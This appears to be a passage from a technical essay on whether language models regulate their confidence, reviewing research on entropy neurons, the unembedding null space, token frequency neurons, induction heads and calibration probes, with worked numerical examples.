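The gap between confidence and outcome looks steadier than entropy. In the experiment by Lufkin and colleagues, the models' average surprise at the actual tokens stayed between 0 and 4% above their average entropy at every context length, even as entropy fell by more than one bit. This resembles entropy calibration, which training on prediction loss could produce without the model regulating its confidence as it predicts.

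A match between average entropy and average surprise is also weaker than calibration in the usual sense, as Lufkin and colleagues warn, because errors can cancel. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, giving its favourite a probability of 0.9 in half the cases and 0.8 in the other half. If it is right 80% of the time in the first group and 96% in the second, its average surprise and average entropy are both about 0.41 nats, yet it is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Scheibner and colleagues found that the averages agreed at long contexts for three of four models, but the entropy of Qwen3-8B was consistently lower than its surprise.

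Keeping entropy at a given value wouldn't keep calibration error at zero either. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares GPT-2 Medium with versions without LayerNorm. With three entropy neurons removed, the models had the same average entropy, about 2.785, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a network would need many known outcomes to measure its calibration error and correct it. For example, the gap between an accuracy of 0.7 and one of 0.8 reaches two standard errors after about 84 predictions with known outcomes. The network also has to produce its logits before the next token arrives, so no layer can use the outcome of the prediction it is helping to make.

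As a model reads a long document, each new token shows how good the previous prediction was, and attention could carry this information forward. The network might then become less confident in a document where its predictions had repeatedly been poor. But these predictions are only a small sample of its record, and the next one may be much easier or harder than the last few. For the next prediction, the network can at best use an internal estimate of how likely it is to be right. Training could in principle create such an estimate by linking features of the context to how often similar predictions succeeded, but whether trained models contain one is an empirical question.

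### A reference that depends on context

The most defensible version of the hypothesis is that the network compares its confidence with this estimate and changes the logit scale to bring the two closer. Let *c* be the top token's probability before the correction and *q* the estimated chance that this token is right. A correction that removes a fraction *g* of the error leaves a confidence of

q + (1 − g)(c − q)

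If c is 0.95, q is 0.70 and g is 0.8, the final confidence is 0.75.

The correction has to depend on c as well as q. A network could instead choose a logit scale from q alone, which would be feedforward, like the heater that turns on at sunset. Either could give suitable confidence on undisturbed text, but only a network that compares c with q would correct an artificial change in c.

Letting the reference vary also creates a risk of explaining too much, since one could call any entropy the set point for its context. To avoid this, an experimenter can take the intact model's confidence on the same text as the reference, then disturb the confidence while leaving the estimate alone. A regulator with a fixed target would also oppose such a disturbance, so telling the hypotheses apart takes other experiments:

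| Experiment | Fixed entropy target | Fixed logit scale | Reference set by an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two texts with the same logits before correction but different estimates of being right | same correction | same correction | lower final confidence where the estimate is lower |
| Raise a rival token's logit without changing the scale | scale changes to offset the change in entropy | no response | scale changes to bring the top token's probability back towards the estimate |
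| Lower the estimate without changing the text or the logits before correction | no response | no response | confidence falls |
| Switch off the correction | entropies spread further from the target | scale varies more between texts | confidence moves away from the estimate |

A network could regulate its confidence well and still be badly calibrated, because the estimate itself could be wrong. A thermostat whose thermometer reads 3 °C too high will keep a room steadily 3 °C too cold. Similarly, a network that estimates its chance of being right at 0.95, on a text where it is right only 70% of the time, would keep returning to 0.95 after each disturbance.

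## How entropy neurons change confidence through the final normalisation

A network can hold its confidence at a set point only if it has a component that can change that confidence. The best-studied candidates are a few neurons in the last MLP layer. Researchers noticed such neurons before anyone connected them with confidence.

### Long weight vectors that barely affect the logits

Some neurons in GPT-2 Medium are active on almost any text. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) found them while testing a tool that draws a model's computation as a graph. They ran the model on 100 factual prompts, such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons was among the layer's 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally long output weight vectors. To see which tokens the vectors favoured, Katz and Belinkov passed each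 one through the final normalisation and the unembedding, as if it were a complete residual stream. The resulting distributions were unusually flat, so the neurons didn't seem to favour any token much. Katz and Belinkov guessed that the neurons act as regularisers, adding a roughly constant bias to the stream, but they did not test this by changing the activations.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* started from the fact that GPT-2 is trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight vector therefore stays long only if training on prediction loss keeps rebuilding it, which suggests that it does something useful. In a retrained copy of GPT-2 Medium, neuron 945 of the last layer had the 15th largest weight norm in the model, yet its effect varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron. This is odd, because a last-layer neuron can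 influence only the logits.

The experimenters suspected that neuron 945, which they called an entropy neuron, worked through LayerNorm. They fixed its activation at a series of values and did the same with 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. Raising neuron 945's activation increased LayerNorm's denominator and the entropy of the output, but left the rank of the true next token mostly the same. The loss rose if the model had been underconfident and fell if it had been overconfident.

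The experimenters called the neuron with the opposite effect an anti-entropy neuron. It sits one layer earlier, and its output vector points nearly opposite to the entropy neuron's, with a cosine similarity of −0.886. A retrained GPT-2 Small had an even more striking pair. But in some contexts, raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, and the experimenters warned that the true mechanism might be more complicated.

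### Finding the directions that the unembedding ignores

Stolfo and colleagues worked out how a neuron can have such long output weights and so little direct effect. They first selected neurons with a measure that *Universal Neurons* had introduced, the variance of a neuron's effect across the vocabulary:

LogitVar(**w**) = variance over all tokens *t* of **u**_t · **w** / (‖**u**_t‖ ‖**w**‖)

Here **w** is the neuron's output weight vector and **u**_t is the unembedding row for token *t*. Each term is the cosine between the two vectors. If a neuron had a cosine of 0.02 with every token, its LogitVar would be zero. It would add about the same amount to every logit, and a uniform shift does not change the softmax output. A neuron with a cosine of 0.3 with tokens that represent years and −0.1 with all other tokens would have a much higher LogitVar.

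LogitVar doesn't measure how strong a neuron is, because the formula divides by the norm of **w**. Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked for neurons with both a low LogitVar and a large norm, and chose six of the 3,072 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

One would not expect the unembedding to hide so much of what these neurons write. It turns 768 numbers into 50,257, which leaves plenty of room for every direction in the stream to affect the logits differently. To see whether it ignores some directions anyway, Stolfo and colleagues computed its singular value decomposition,

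W_U = U Σ Vᵀ

This gives 768 directions in the residual stream, all at right angles to one another, each with a singular value. Moving the (normalised) stream by one unit along a direction with singular value *s* changes the list of 50,257 logits by a vector of length *s*. For example, if two directions have singular values of 10 and 0.1, moving the stream by 4 units along the first changes the logits by a vector of length 40, while the same movement along the second changes them by a vector of length 0.4.

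Before decomposing the matrix, Stolfo and colleagues subtracted each column's average over the vocabulary from that column. This removes any shift common to all tokens, so the singular values measure only changes that affect the softmax output.

In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768. The dozen or so directions after the drop form the "effective" null space, so called because a true null space would have singular values of exactly zero. All six entropy neurons write almost exclusively in these directions.

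The share of a neuron's output that lies in the null space gives another way to identify entropy neurons. If V₀ contains the *k* directions with the smallest singular values, then

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ**w**‖ / ‖**w**‖

For GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues set *k* to 12. A randomly oriented vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125, so a value near one is very unlikely to arise by chance. But ρ is a ratio of lengths, and perpendicular lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so a neuron with ρ = 0.98 still writes a vector whose visible part is √(1 − 0.98²), or about 20%, of its full length. The visible part can matter if the neuron's output weight vector is long enough.

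### From a longer stream to a flatter prediction

In the earlier example, the part of the stream that the unembedding reads has length 3. If the stream starts with nothing in the null space and the logits of "cup", "glass" and "bowl" are 4, 2 and 0, an entropy neuron that adds a vector of length 4 in the null space multiplies the logits by 3/5, as before, giving 2.4, 1.2 and 0. The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.75 nats, while the ranking stays the same.

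| Length in the null space | Total length | Logits | Probability of "cup" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 3.79, 1.90, 0 | 0.853 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 3.33, 1.66, 0 | 0.816 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.4, 1.2, 0 | 0.718 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 8.54 | 1.40, 0.70, 0 | 0.574 | 0.95 |

The first unit of length raises the entropy by only 0.03 nats, because adding a short vector at right angles to a long one barely increases the total length. The same neuron therefore has a larger effect when the residual stream already has a sizeable component in the direction the neuron writes to.

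A neuron can also lower the entropy when the stream's existing component along its direction has the opposite sign. If that component is −4, adding 2 shortens it to −2, and the entropy falls from 0.75 to 0.56. An anti-entropy neuron can work this way, by cancelling what other parts of the model have written in the null space. This may also explain why raising an entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy.

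Whether the flatter prediction is better depends on the next token. When the null-space length goes from 0 to 4, the loss rises from 0.14 to 0.33 if the next token is "cup" and falls from 4.14 to 2.73 if it is "bowl".

In models with LayerNorm, entropy neurons can sometimes change the ranking of tokens, because LayerNorm adds its learned constant after dividing, so the constant's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink with the rest. Suppose the stream contributes 2.10 and 2.00 to the logits of two tokens, and the constant contributes 0 and 0.08. The first token leads by 2.10 to 2.08. Doubling the denominator halves only the stream's contribution, so the second token then leads by 1.08 to 1.05. RMSNorm has no such constant, so in a Llama model a push entirely inside a true null space can't change the order of the tokens.

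### Freezing the normalisation scale

To check that the neurons work this way, Stolfo and colleagues compared each neuron's total effect with its direct effect, which they measured with the LayerNorm denominator frozen. In the example above, removing a null-space push of length 4 would normally lower the entropy from 0.75 to 0.44, but would not change it if the denominator were frozen.

The experiment used 100 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long. Stolfo and colleagues replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its mean and recorded the absolute change in loss at each token. They used absolute changes because an entropy neuron lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others, so its effects could otherwise cancel in the average. Freezing the denominator made no significant difference to the effect of 100 randomly selected neurons. It greatly reduced the effect of the six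 entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction of its original size.

They summarised each neuron by

share through the normalisation = 1 − (direct effect / total effect)

If removing a neuron changes the loss by 0.05 on average, and by 0.01 with the denominator frozen, the share of its effect that passes through the denominator is 80%. A strong neuron that promotes one token also lengthens the residual stream, so it can have a sizeable effect through the denominator too, but its share would still be low because most of its effect is direct. Across the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the highest shares.

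These results suggest that the neurons do more than add a constant, because mean ablation has no effect on a neuron whose activation never varies. The neurons may also contribute a constant amount of entropy, but this experiment couldn't detect it.

Models retrained to work without LayerNorm provide further support. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the equivalent neurons in these models keep their long output vectors and low LogitVar, but that removing these neurons has almost no effect on the loss.

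### How much the mechanism varies between models

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. All had some last-layer neurons that wrote mainly into the effective null space. In LLaMA2 7B, removing these neurons changed the entropy noticeably but rarely changed the top token.

About 80% of the effect runs through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% does in the Pythia models and Gemma. In those models, freezing the denominator leaves more than half of the effect, so the name "entropy neurons" describes only part of what the neurons do. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that architecture and training settings explain the difference, but they did not test this in detail.

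Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in a partly different set of models. They chose neurons with a low LogitVar and a high ρ and, unlike earlier researchers, did not require a large norm:

| Model | Dimensions of the stream | Dimensions they assigned to the null space | Entropy neurons chosen in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 40 | 6 of 3,072 |
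| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 48 | about 9 of 8,192 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 48 | 12 of 8,192 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 96 | about 14 of 14,336 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 96 | about 10 of 14,336 |

For GPT-2 Small, they assigned 40 directions to the null space, while Stolfo and colleagues assigned 12. The boundary is therefore partly the researcher's choice. That choice affects how impressive a given ρ is, since a random vector would have a ρ of about 0.23 with 40 directions and 0.125 with 12.

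In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that met both criteria had shorter output vectors than other neurons. This weakens the argument from weight decay for that model, because weight decay penalises short vectors only slightly, so they could survive training without being especially useful. Tighidet and colleagues measured how the neurons affected the model's answers, but not how they affected entropy or whether they acted through the normalisation. Their work shows that neurons with the right kind of weights exist in newer models, but it doesn't repeat the frozen-scale experiment.

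It does test whether these neurons leave the top token unchanged. Each prompt contained a false statement and then repeated its beginning, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model always picked its most probable token, and the experimenters recorded whether the answer copied the false statement, came from the model's own knowledge, or did neither. Replacing the entropy neurons' activations with their means changed which of these three categories the answer fell into for 0.1% to 1.0% of the prompts, depending on the model, which fits the description of entropy neurons well.

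Tighidet and colleagues got very different results when they set all of the chosen neurons to three standard deviations above their means, or to the highest value observed if that was lower. The source of the answer changed for 99.5% of the prompts in Llama-3-8B, and for between 1.0% and 7.8% in the other four models. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, so rescaling its logits could not have changed any of these answers. The change must have come from the part of the neurons' output that the unembedding converts into logits. That part is small in ordinary use, but it is evidently large enough to change the answers when all the neurons are strongly active at once.

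After a base model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, which noticeably changes its token probabilities. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons account for this change in confidence by comparing base and further-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. From the last layer of each, the researchers took the quarter of neurons with the largest weight norms and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar. The two versions of each model shared most of these neurons, with nearly the same norms and LogitVar, so the researchers concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

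This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A neuron's activation can change while its output weights stay the same, because further training also alters the earlier layers that supply its input. The choice of neurons is also questionable for Llama-3.1-8B. If its entropy neurons have output vectors with small norms, as those of Llama-3-8B do, selecting from the neurons with the largest norms would miss them.

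None of these studies looked for entropy neurons in a model with more than 8 billion parameters. It remains unknown whether much larger models have them and, if so, how much of their effect runs through the normalisation.

### Why training leaves a null space

Dropout may explain why the unembedding ignores a dozen directions, which seems to waste capacity. This training technique sets randomly chosen numbers to zero at each step. A network trained this way can't rely on any single number, so it tends to store the same information in several places. Stolfo and colleagues expected this duplication to make the columns of the unembedding partly dependent on one another, which would produce small singular values.

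Stolfo and colleagues tested this on two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training had applied dropout to the residual stream. The unembedding's singular values were generally lower in the version with dropout, especially the ten or so smallest. So dropout seems to enlarge the null space, or at least to make it more pronounced. They suggest that dropout also encourages entropy neurons, but they compared only the unembeddings of one pair of models, which doesn't establish whether the dropout version had more or stronger entropy neurons.

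If dropout creates the null space, the null space may not affect confidence at first. The model might then learn to use these otherwise unused directions to regulate confidence later in training.

The null space has at least one other use. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in LLaMA2 models and called them "dark" because they affect the logits only indirectly. LLaMA2 7B has about 205 of these directions, which should include most of the 40 that Stolfo and colleagues used for the same model.

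Cancedda found that these directions carry the signal for attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant, so heads with nothing useful to copy put most of their attention on the first token of the text. In LLaMA2 13B, an early MLP layer marks this token by adding a long vector to its stream, almost entirely in the dark directions. The mark stays through most of the network, until the last few layers erase it.

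Removing the dark directions from the stream after an early layer made predictions much worse on a sample of 405 English prompts. Predictions were still clearly worse when Cancedda removed the directions only from the first token. Swapping the dark parts of all the other tokens with those from different prompts did not raise the loss by a comparable amount. So in the early and middle layers, the dark directions seem to matter mainly because of attention sinks.

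This makes it harder to infer a purpose from the null space alone. Both uses need directions that have no effect through the unembedding, because marking a token for attention heads should not promote random tokens, and rescaling the logits should not reorder them. They can share these directions because they mostly operate in different places. The mark is on the first token and is gone by the end of the network, while entropy neurons write in the last layer at every position.

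### Token frequency neurons

A model can also change its confidence by moving its prediction towards the overall frequencies of tokens. Without any context, the best prediction would match these frequencies, giving "the" a high probability and "otter" a low one. Stolfo and colleagues found that as the entropy of Pythia 410M's predictions rises, the predictions come closer to these frequencies. They used this model because its training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurs.

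To find neurons that control this, they took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average. The resulting vector **v** has one entry per token, positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. Adding a positive multiple of **v** to the logits makes common tokens more likely.

Suppose the logits for "cup", "glass" and "bowl" are again 4, 2 and 0, and **v** is (−1, 1, 0), so "glass" is the most common word and "cup" the rarest. Adding half of **v** gives logits of 3.5, 2.5 and 0. The probability of "cup" falls from 0.87 to 0.72, about as much as with the entropy neuron in the earlier example, but nearly all of that probability goes to "glass", which rises to 0.26, while "bowl" stays at 0.02. The entropy is 0.67 nats. Adding one and a half times **v** would put "glass" first, which a change of logit scale cannot do.

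The test for these neurons resembles the frozen-scale experiment. Stolfo and colleagues removed a neuron and then restored the original amount of **v** in the logits:

corrected logits = **l**′ + ((**l** · **v** − **l**′ · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²) **v**

Here **l** and **l**′ are the logits before and after removing the neuron. If the neuron had added half of **v** in the example, removing it would change the logits from (3.5, 2.5, 0) to (4, 2, 0). The dot products with **v** are −1 and −2, and ‖**v**‖² is 2, so the formula adds half of **v** back. This returns the logits to (3.5, 2.5, 0), which means this neuron affects the output only through token frequency.

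Real neurons don't act only through this direction, but it accounted for much of the effect of some neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M. Stolfo and colleagues called these token frequency neurons and found others in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, where the direction accounted for about 60% of the effect. In Pythia 1B, these neurons moved predictions towards or away from the token frequencies about as strongly as the entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons had a much larger effect.

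When neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M becomes more active, the model's predictions become less confident and closer to the overall token frequencies, even though the neuron's output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency would justify, so suppressing them brings the predictions closer to the true frequencies.

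Token frequency neurons do not depend on the null space. Cancedda found that the direction with by far the largest singular value in LLaMA2 closely tracks token frequency, so even a small push along it changes the logits a lot. A network could therefore still change its confidence through token frequencies if an experimenter froze the normalisation scale.

### The first of the five tests

Entropy neurons pass the first test for homeostasis, which was whether some component can change output confidence by itself. Setting a single neuron's activation by hand changes the entropy, and replacing the activation with its mean shows that the neuron's ordinary variation also affects it. In GPT-2 Small, limiting one neuron cut the entropy by up to 70% on repeated text.

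Entropy neurons are unlikely to be the only components that adjust confidence. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, tracked the confidence of several open models through their layers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They found that confidence kept changing in the upper layers after the models had settled on an answer. They also found that a small push along one direction in the residual stream improved calibration without reducing accuracy. An adjustment made before the last layer could matter more for regulation than one made by the entropy neurons, because later layers could still respond to the result.

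Entropy neurons pass the first test, but that doesn't show they are part of a regulator. They could respond to excess confidence itself, or only to features of the text that usually go with it, much as the heater turns on at sunset whether or not it is cold. The experiments that located these neurons would give the same results in both cases.

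## What activates entropy neurons, and whether anything senses an error

Repetition is the best-studied situation in which entropy neurons become active. When a phrase recurs, a model can often predict the next token by copying the one that followed the phrase before. Attention heads called induction heads do this copying. At the second "Mr." in a text, for example, an induction head attends to the token after the first "Mr.", such as "Smith", and raises that token's logit. The model can become very confident within a few tokens, so any mechanism in the network that limits excess confidence should have a visible effect here.

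### Entropy neurons on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages of web text, repeated each one once, and ran GPT-2 Small on the resulting 200 tokens. Loss and entropy both fell sharply on the repeat. Four of the six entropy neurons changed their average activation substantially, and no other neurons in the last layer changed as much as the entropy neurons did.

Neuron 2378 had the largest effect, and its activation kept rising as the repeat went on. The experimenters clipped its activation during the repeat so that it could not exceed its mean from the first pass. This cut the entropy on the repeat by up to 70%, so the neuron's extra activity had been keeping the model from becoming even more confident.

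Entropy still fell on the repeat when the neuron worked normally, so the neuron offset only part of the fall. For example, if entropy were 3 nats on the first pass and 1 nat on the repeat, and clipping the neuron lowered the second figure to 0.3, the neuron would have reduced the fall from 2.7 nats to 2, or by about 26%. A feedback controller with the same effect would have a gain of only 0.35, which is the 0.7 nats it corrected divided by the 2 nats that remained.

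A regulator whose reference depends on context would not restore the earlier level anyway, because repeated text is easier to predict. In this experiment the second half always matched the first, so the ideal entropy was close to zero and the neuron moved the predictions away from it. Its response makes more sense in ordinary text, where a repeated phrase often continues differently. Stolfo and colleagues also tested 1,000 passages of web text in which a six-token phrase occurred twice by chance. Clipping neuron 2378 in these passages lowered the entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 2870, was most active on the first few tokens of a repeat, when it is least certain that the text will continue as before. For example, a second "Mr." might introduce someone else.

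Clipping neurons 584 and 2123, however, slightly raised the entropy, so their response to the repeated text had been making the model more confident. Clipping three token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M had the same effect. This means that only some of these neurons oppose high confidence on repeated text.

### The cost and benefit of hedging

Stolfo and colleagues describe neuron 2378 as a hedging mechanism. They clipped it on ordinary web text and compared the loss token by token. The neuron slightly raised the loss where the model was right and prevented very large losses where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", as in "mesotherapy", but the text continued differently. The neuron was active there and reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed a similar pattern.

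Whether hedging lowers the average loss depends on how often confident predictions fail. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 2 and 0, an entropy neuron raised the loss by 0.19 when the next token was "cup" and lowered it by 1.41 when the next token was "bowl". If the next token were always one of these two, the neuron would lower the average loss whenever "bowl" came next more than about 12% of the time.

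A neuron can therefore be useful without detecting mistakes. It only has to be active in contexts where confident predictions fail often enough, and any feature of the text that marks such contexts could activate it.

### Conflicts between the context and stored knowledge

Copying can also produce wrong answers, as in the prompts where "Paris is the capital of Italy" is followed by a question about which country Paris is the capital of. Few answers changed source when Tighidet and colleagues replaced the entropy neurons' activations with their mean values. They also recorded the direction of each change and repeated the experiment with 100 random sets of other last-layer neurons, each the same size as the entropy set.

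The table shows the share of answers in each starting category that moved, with the average for the random sets in brackets. "Neither" means the answer matched neither the false statement nor the model's own knowledge.

| Model | Neither → context | Neither → stored knowledge | Stored knowledge → context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 1.1% (0.2%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| GPT-2 Small | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
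| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 3.1% (0.1%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 1.4% (0.4%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. The first column supports this for four of the five models. The evidence is much weaker for the conflict they set out to study, between the context and stored knowledge. In Phi-1.5, the main shift is from neither source to the context, while switches from stored knowledge to the context rise only from 0.2% to 0.4%. In three other models, such switches are rarer than with random neurons. Only Mistral-7B shows a clear increase in these switches, but it shows no increase in the first column.

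The effect in Phi-1.5 comes from 12 of the layer's 8,192 neurons. That is 1.5 per thousand, the figure in the paper's appendix, but the main text mistakenly gives the share as 1.5%.

The experiment may also understate what the neurons do. It replaced their activations with mean values, but every prompt repeats part of itself, so those means probably already include much of the neurons' usual response to repetition. The replacement would leave that response in place. Because the experiment recorded only the answers, it can't show whether the neurons were responding to excess confidence.

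### Answers based on retrieved documents

Many AI systems look up documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Copying from the documents usually helps, because they often contain the right answer. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) examined how induction heads affect the entropy of such answers.

The experiment used correct answers to questions about a given passage, keeping the third of these on which induction heads were most active. Replacing the output of the five strongest induction heads with its mean raised the loss and the entropy more than doing the same to five random heads. It also reduced the activity of the entropy neurons in all three models tested, while replacing the output of random heads made little difference. Replacing the activations of 30 entropy neurons with their means consistently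 lowered the entropy, while doing the same to 50 random neurons had almost no effect.

Induction heads therefore lower entropy by copying and raise it by activating entropy neurons. The first effect must be larger, since removing the heads raised entropy overall. This extends the result on repeated passages to more realistic text, although Kuleshova and colleagues chose their neurons by LogitVar alone and did not check that these neurons act through the final normalisation.

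The neurons added entropy to correct answers, whereas a regulator that compared confidence with the chance of being right should leave well-supported answers alone. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this makes entropy a poor warning sign of unsupported answers. They improved it by multiplying it by a measure of how inactive the induction heads were. The inactivity measure alone ranked an unsupported answer above a supported one 67 to 73% of the time. The attention pattern therefore contains some information about correctness that the model's entropy does not fully reflect.

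### A sign of repetition or a measure of confidence?

Two explanations fit these results equally well. The neurons could respond to a sign that the text is repeating itself, which would be feedforward, or to a measured excess of confidence, which would be feedback. Repetition normally produces both signals, so an experiment has to vary one without the other to tell which the neurons respond to.

Stolfo and colleagues disabled induction heads by making them attend only to the first token of the text, as heads tend to do when they have nothing to copy. Disabling the strongest one lowered neuron 2378's average activation on the repeated text from about 9 to about 4, and disabling two more brought it close to its first-pass level. Disabling similar heads that don't copy had little effect. This shows that induction heads activate the neuron, but disabling them removes both the sign of repetition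 and the extra confidence, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

In their next, more informative experiment, they replaced the strongest head's output on the repeat with its average over the whole repeat. Averaging removes the information about which token to copy but keeps whatever the head writes every time it copies. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so most of the head's influence on the neuron seems to come from a general signal that copying is under way. This favours the feedforward explanation. The result would be more decisive if the replacement had also made the model much less confident. It may not have, because other heads could still copy the right token. The experimenters reported only the neurons' activations, not the model's confidence.

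Supplying the same average output during the first pass barely raised the activation. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that later components combine this output with a signal from heads that detect duplicate tokens, and activate the neuron only when both are present. But the activation would also have stayed low if the neuron responded to confidence, because nothing in the first pass would have made the model unusually confident.

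A single neuron could not easily measure confidence by itself, because its activation depends on a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, which measures how far the stream points in one direction. A model can be just as confident when it strongly favours "cup" as when it strongly favours "glass", although the stream points in different directions in the two cases. Earlier layers would have to turn all these cases into one signal that grows with confidence, whichever token the model favours.

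Some processing occurs between the induction heads and the entropy neurons. For five of the six entropy neurons, the strong direct inputs on repeated text came from late MLP layers and one attention head in the last layer, while the induction heads' direct contribution often had the wrong sign. What these intermediate components compute is unknown. A better test would use text without repetition and raise the model's confidence by adding a vector to the residual stream just before the last MLP layer. It would then check whether the neuron's activation rises. The vector would have to avoid the neuron's input direction, or it would activate the neuron directly.

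### No path back from the output

Even if an entropy neuron did respond to confidence, it could not respond to the confidence of the finished prediction, because all the neurons in the last MLP layer read the same input before the network computes the logits.

Suppose the stream entering the layer implies an entropy 0.6 nats below the reference, and six neurons each add 0.1 nats. (Real contributions would not add up so neatly.) If an experimenter removes one neuron, the other five still add 0.1 nats each, because their input has not changed, and the entropy ends up 0.1 nats below the reference. By contrast, a thermostat controlling six heaters would run the other five longer if one broke.

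A correction at the next token couldn't use the entropy neurons' output directly. Each attention layer reads earlier positions' streams as they stood on entering that layer, and the entropy neurons write to the stream in the last MLP layer, after the last attention layer. Their output can therefore affect later text only through the token that the software picks.

If the software always picks the most probable token, a neuron that changes only the entropy doesn't affect the text, since the software picks "cup" whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.95. If the software samples at random, a flatter distribution produces surprising tokens more often. Later layers could in principle detect this by comparing the tokens with predictions formed in earlier layers, though they would need many tokens to detect a small error. This feedback can't explain the 70% effect, because that experiment used a fixed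 text.

Attention could still carry forward a confidence estimate from an earlier layer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) cites Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who showed that models store a confidence signal at positions next to the answer and retrieve it later. That signal concerns the confidence a model states in words, which can differ from its token probabilities.

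### Does the network estimate its chance of being right?

Feedback would also require an internal estimate of the chance of being right. Researchers look for this estimate with probes, which are small statistical models trained to predict a quantity from the language model's activations without changing the language model's weights.

Miao and Ungar had models answer each question 50 times to measure how often they were right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the output of a linear probe at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, had a correlation of 0.80 with this accuracy after grouping into bins. On new questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that forecasts real events. In pairs of one right and one wrong forecast, a probe applied before the model started to reason gave the right one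 the higher score about 76% of the time.

These probes might be detecting only confidence. A reasonably calibrated model is usually right when it is confident, so confidence alone would predict accuracy. A regulator needs a signal of the difference between confidence and accuracy.

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, trained probes to predict this difference on multiple-choice questions. For an option with probability *p*, the target is 1 − p if the option is correct and −p if it is wrong. In later layers, linear probes that used up to 100 combinations of the numbers in the residual stream explained only 6 to 7% of the variance in the target. In one model, the best of 960 attention heads explained 8.5% and the average head 2.2%. The information seems to be spread thinly across the network, with no single component acting as a sensor.

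An R² of 0.07 is less negligible than it sounds, because chance limits how well any probe can predict individual outcomes. Suppose a model always gives its top option a probability of 0.7, and that option is correct on 50% of one half of the questions and 90% of the other. A probe that identified the two halves perfectly would have an R² of only 0.19, since most of the variance comes from chance within each half. In this example, an R² of 0.07 would correspond to accuracies of about 58% and 82%.

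Miao and colleagues then used a more flexible probe to adjust the option probabilities. For an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B on MMLU, the expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.033 and accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.2%. The rise in accuracy means that some of the information the probe used was about which option was right. But the large fall in calibration error is evidence against accurate regulation, because the probe would have had little to correct if the network had already compared its confidence with this information and removed the difference.

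Even so, what the probes find may be passive telemetry that the network never uses.

### Confidence that falls in the last layers

The most suggestive evidence of a correction inside the network comes from Joshi and colleagues. They used the logit lens, which passes the residual stream after each layer through the final normalisation and the unembedding, as if that layer were the last. This gives a provisional prediction for every layer.

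Phi-2's accuracy on the humanities questions in MMLU stayed near 25%, the level of random guessing, until about layer 22. It then rose, levelled off at layer 26 and ended at 47%. The calibration error rose between layers 25 and 28, then fell to 0.035 by the end of the network. The provisional predictions thus became overconfident and then less so, while accuracy hardly changed.

A fixed reduction in confidence would produce the same curve that Joshi and colleagues describe as an active correction. Suppose average confidence at layer 28 is 0.60 and accuracy is 0.47. Training could have set the remaining layers to shrink the logits by the same factor on every question, which would remove the gap without measuring the error. The logit lens may also exaggerate the temporary overconfidence, because training fits the unembedding to the residual stream after the last layer, not after earlier ones.

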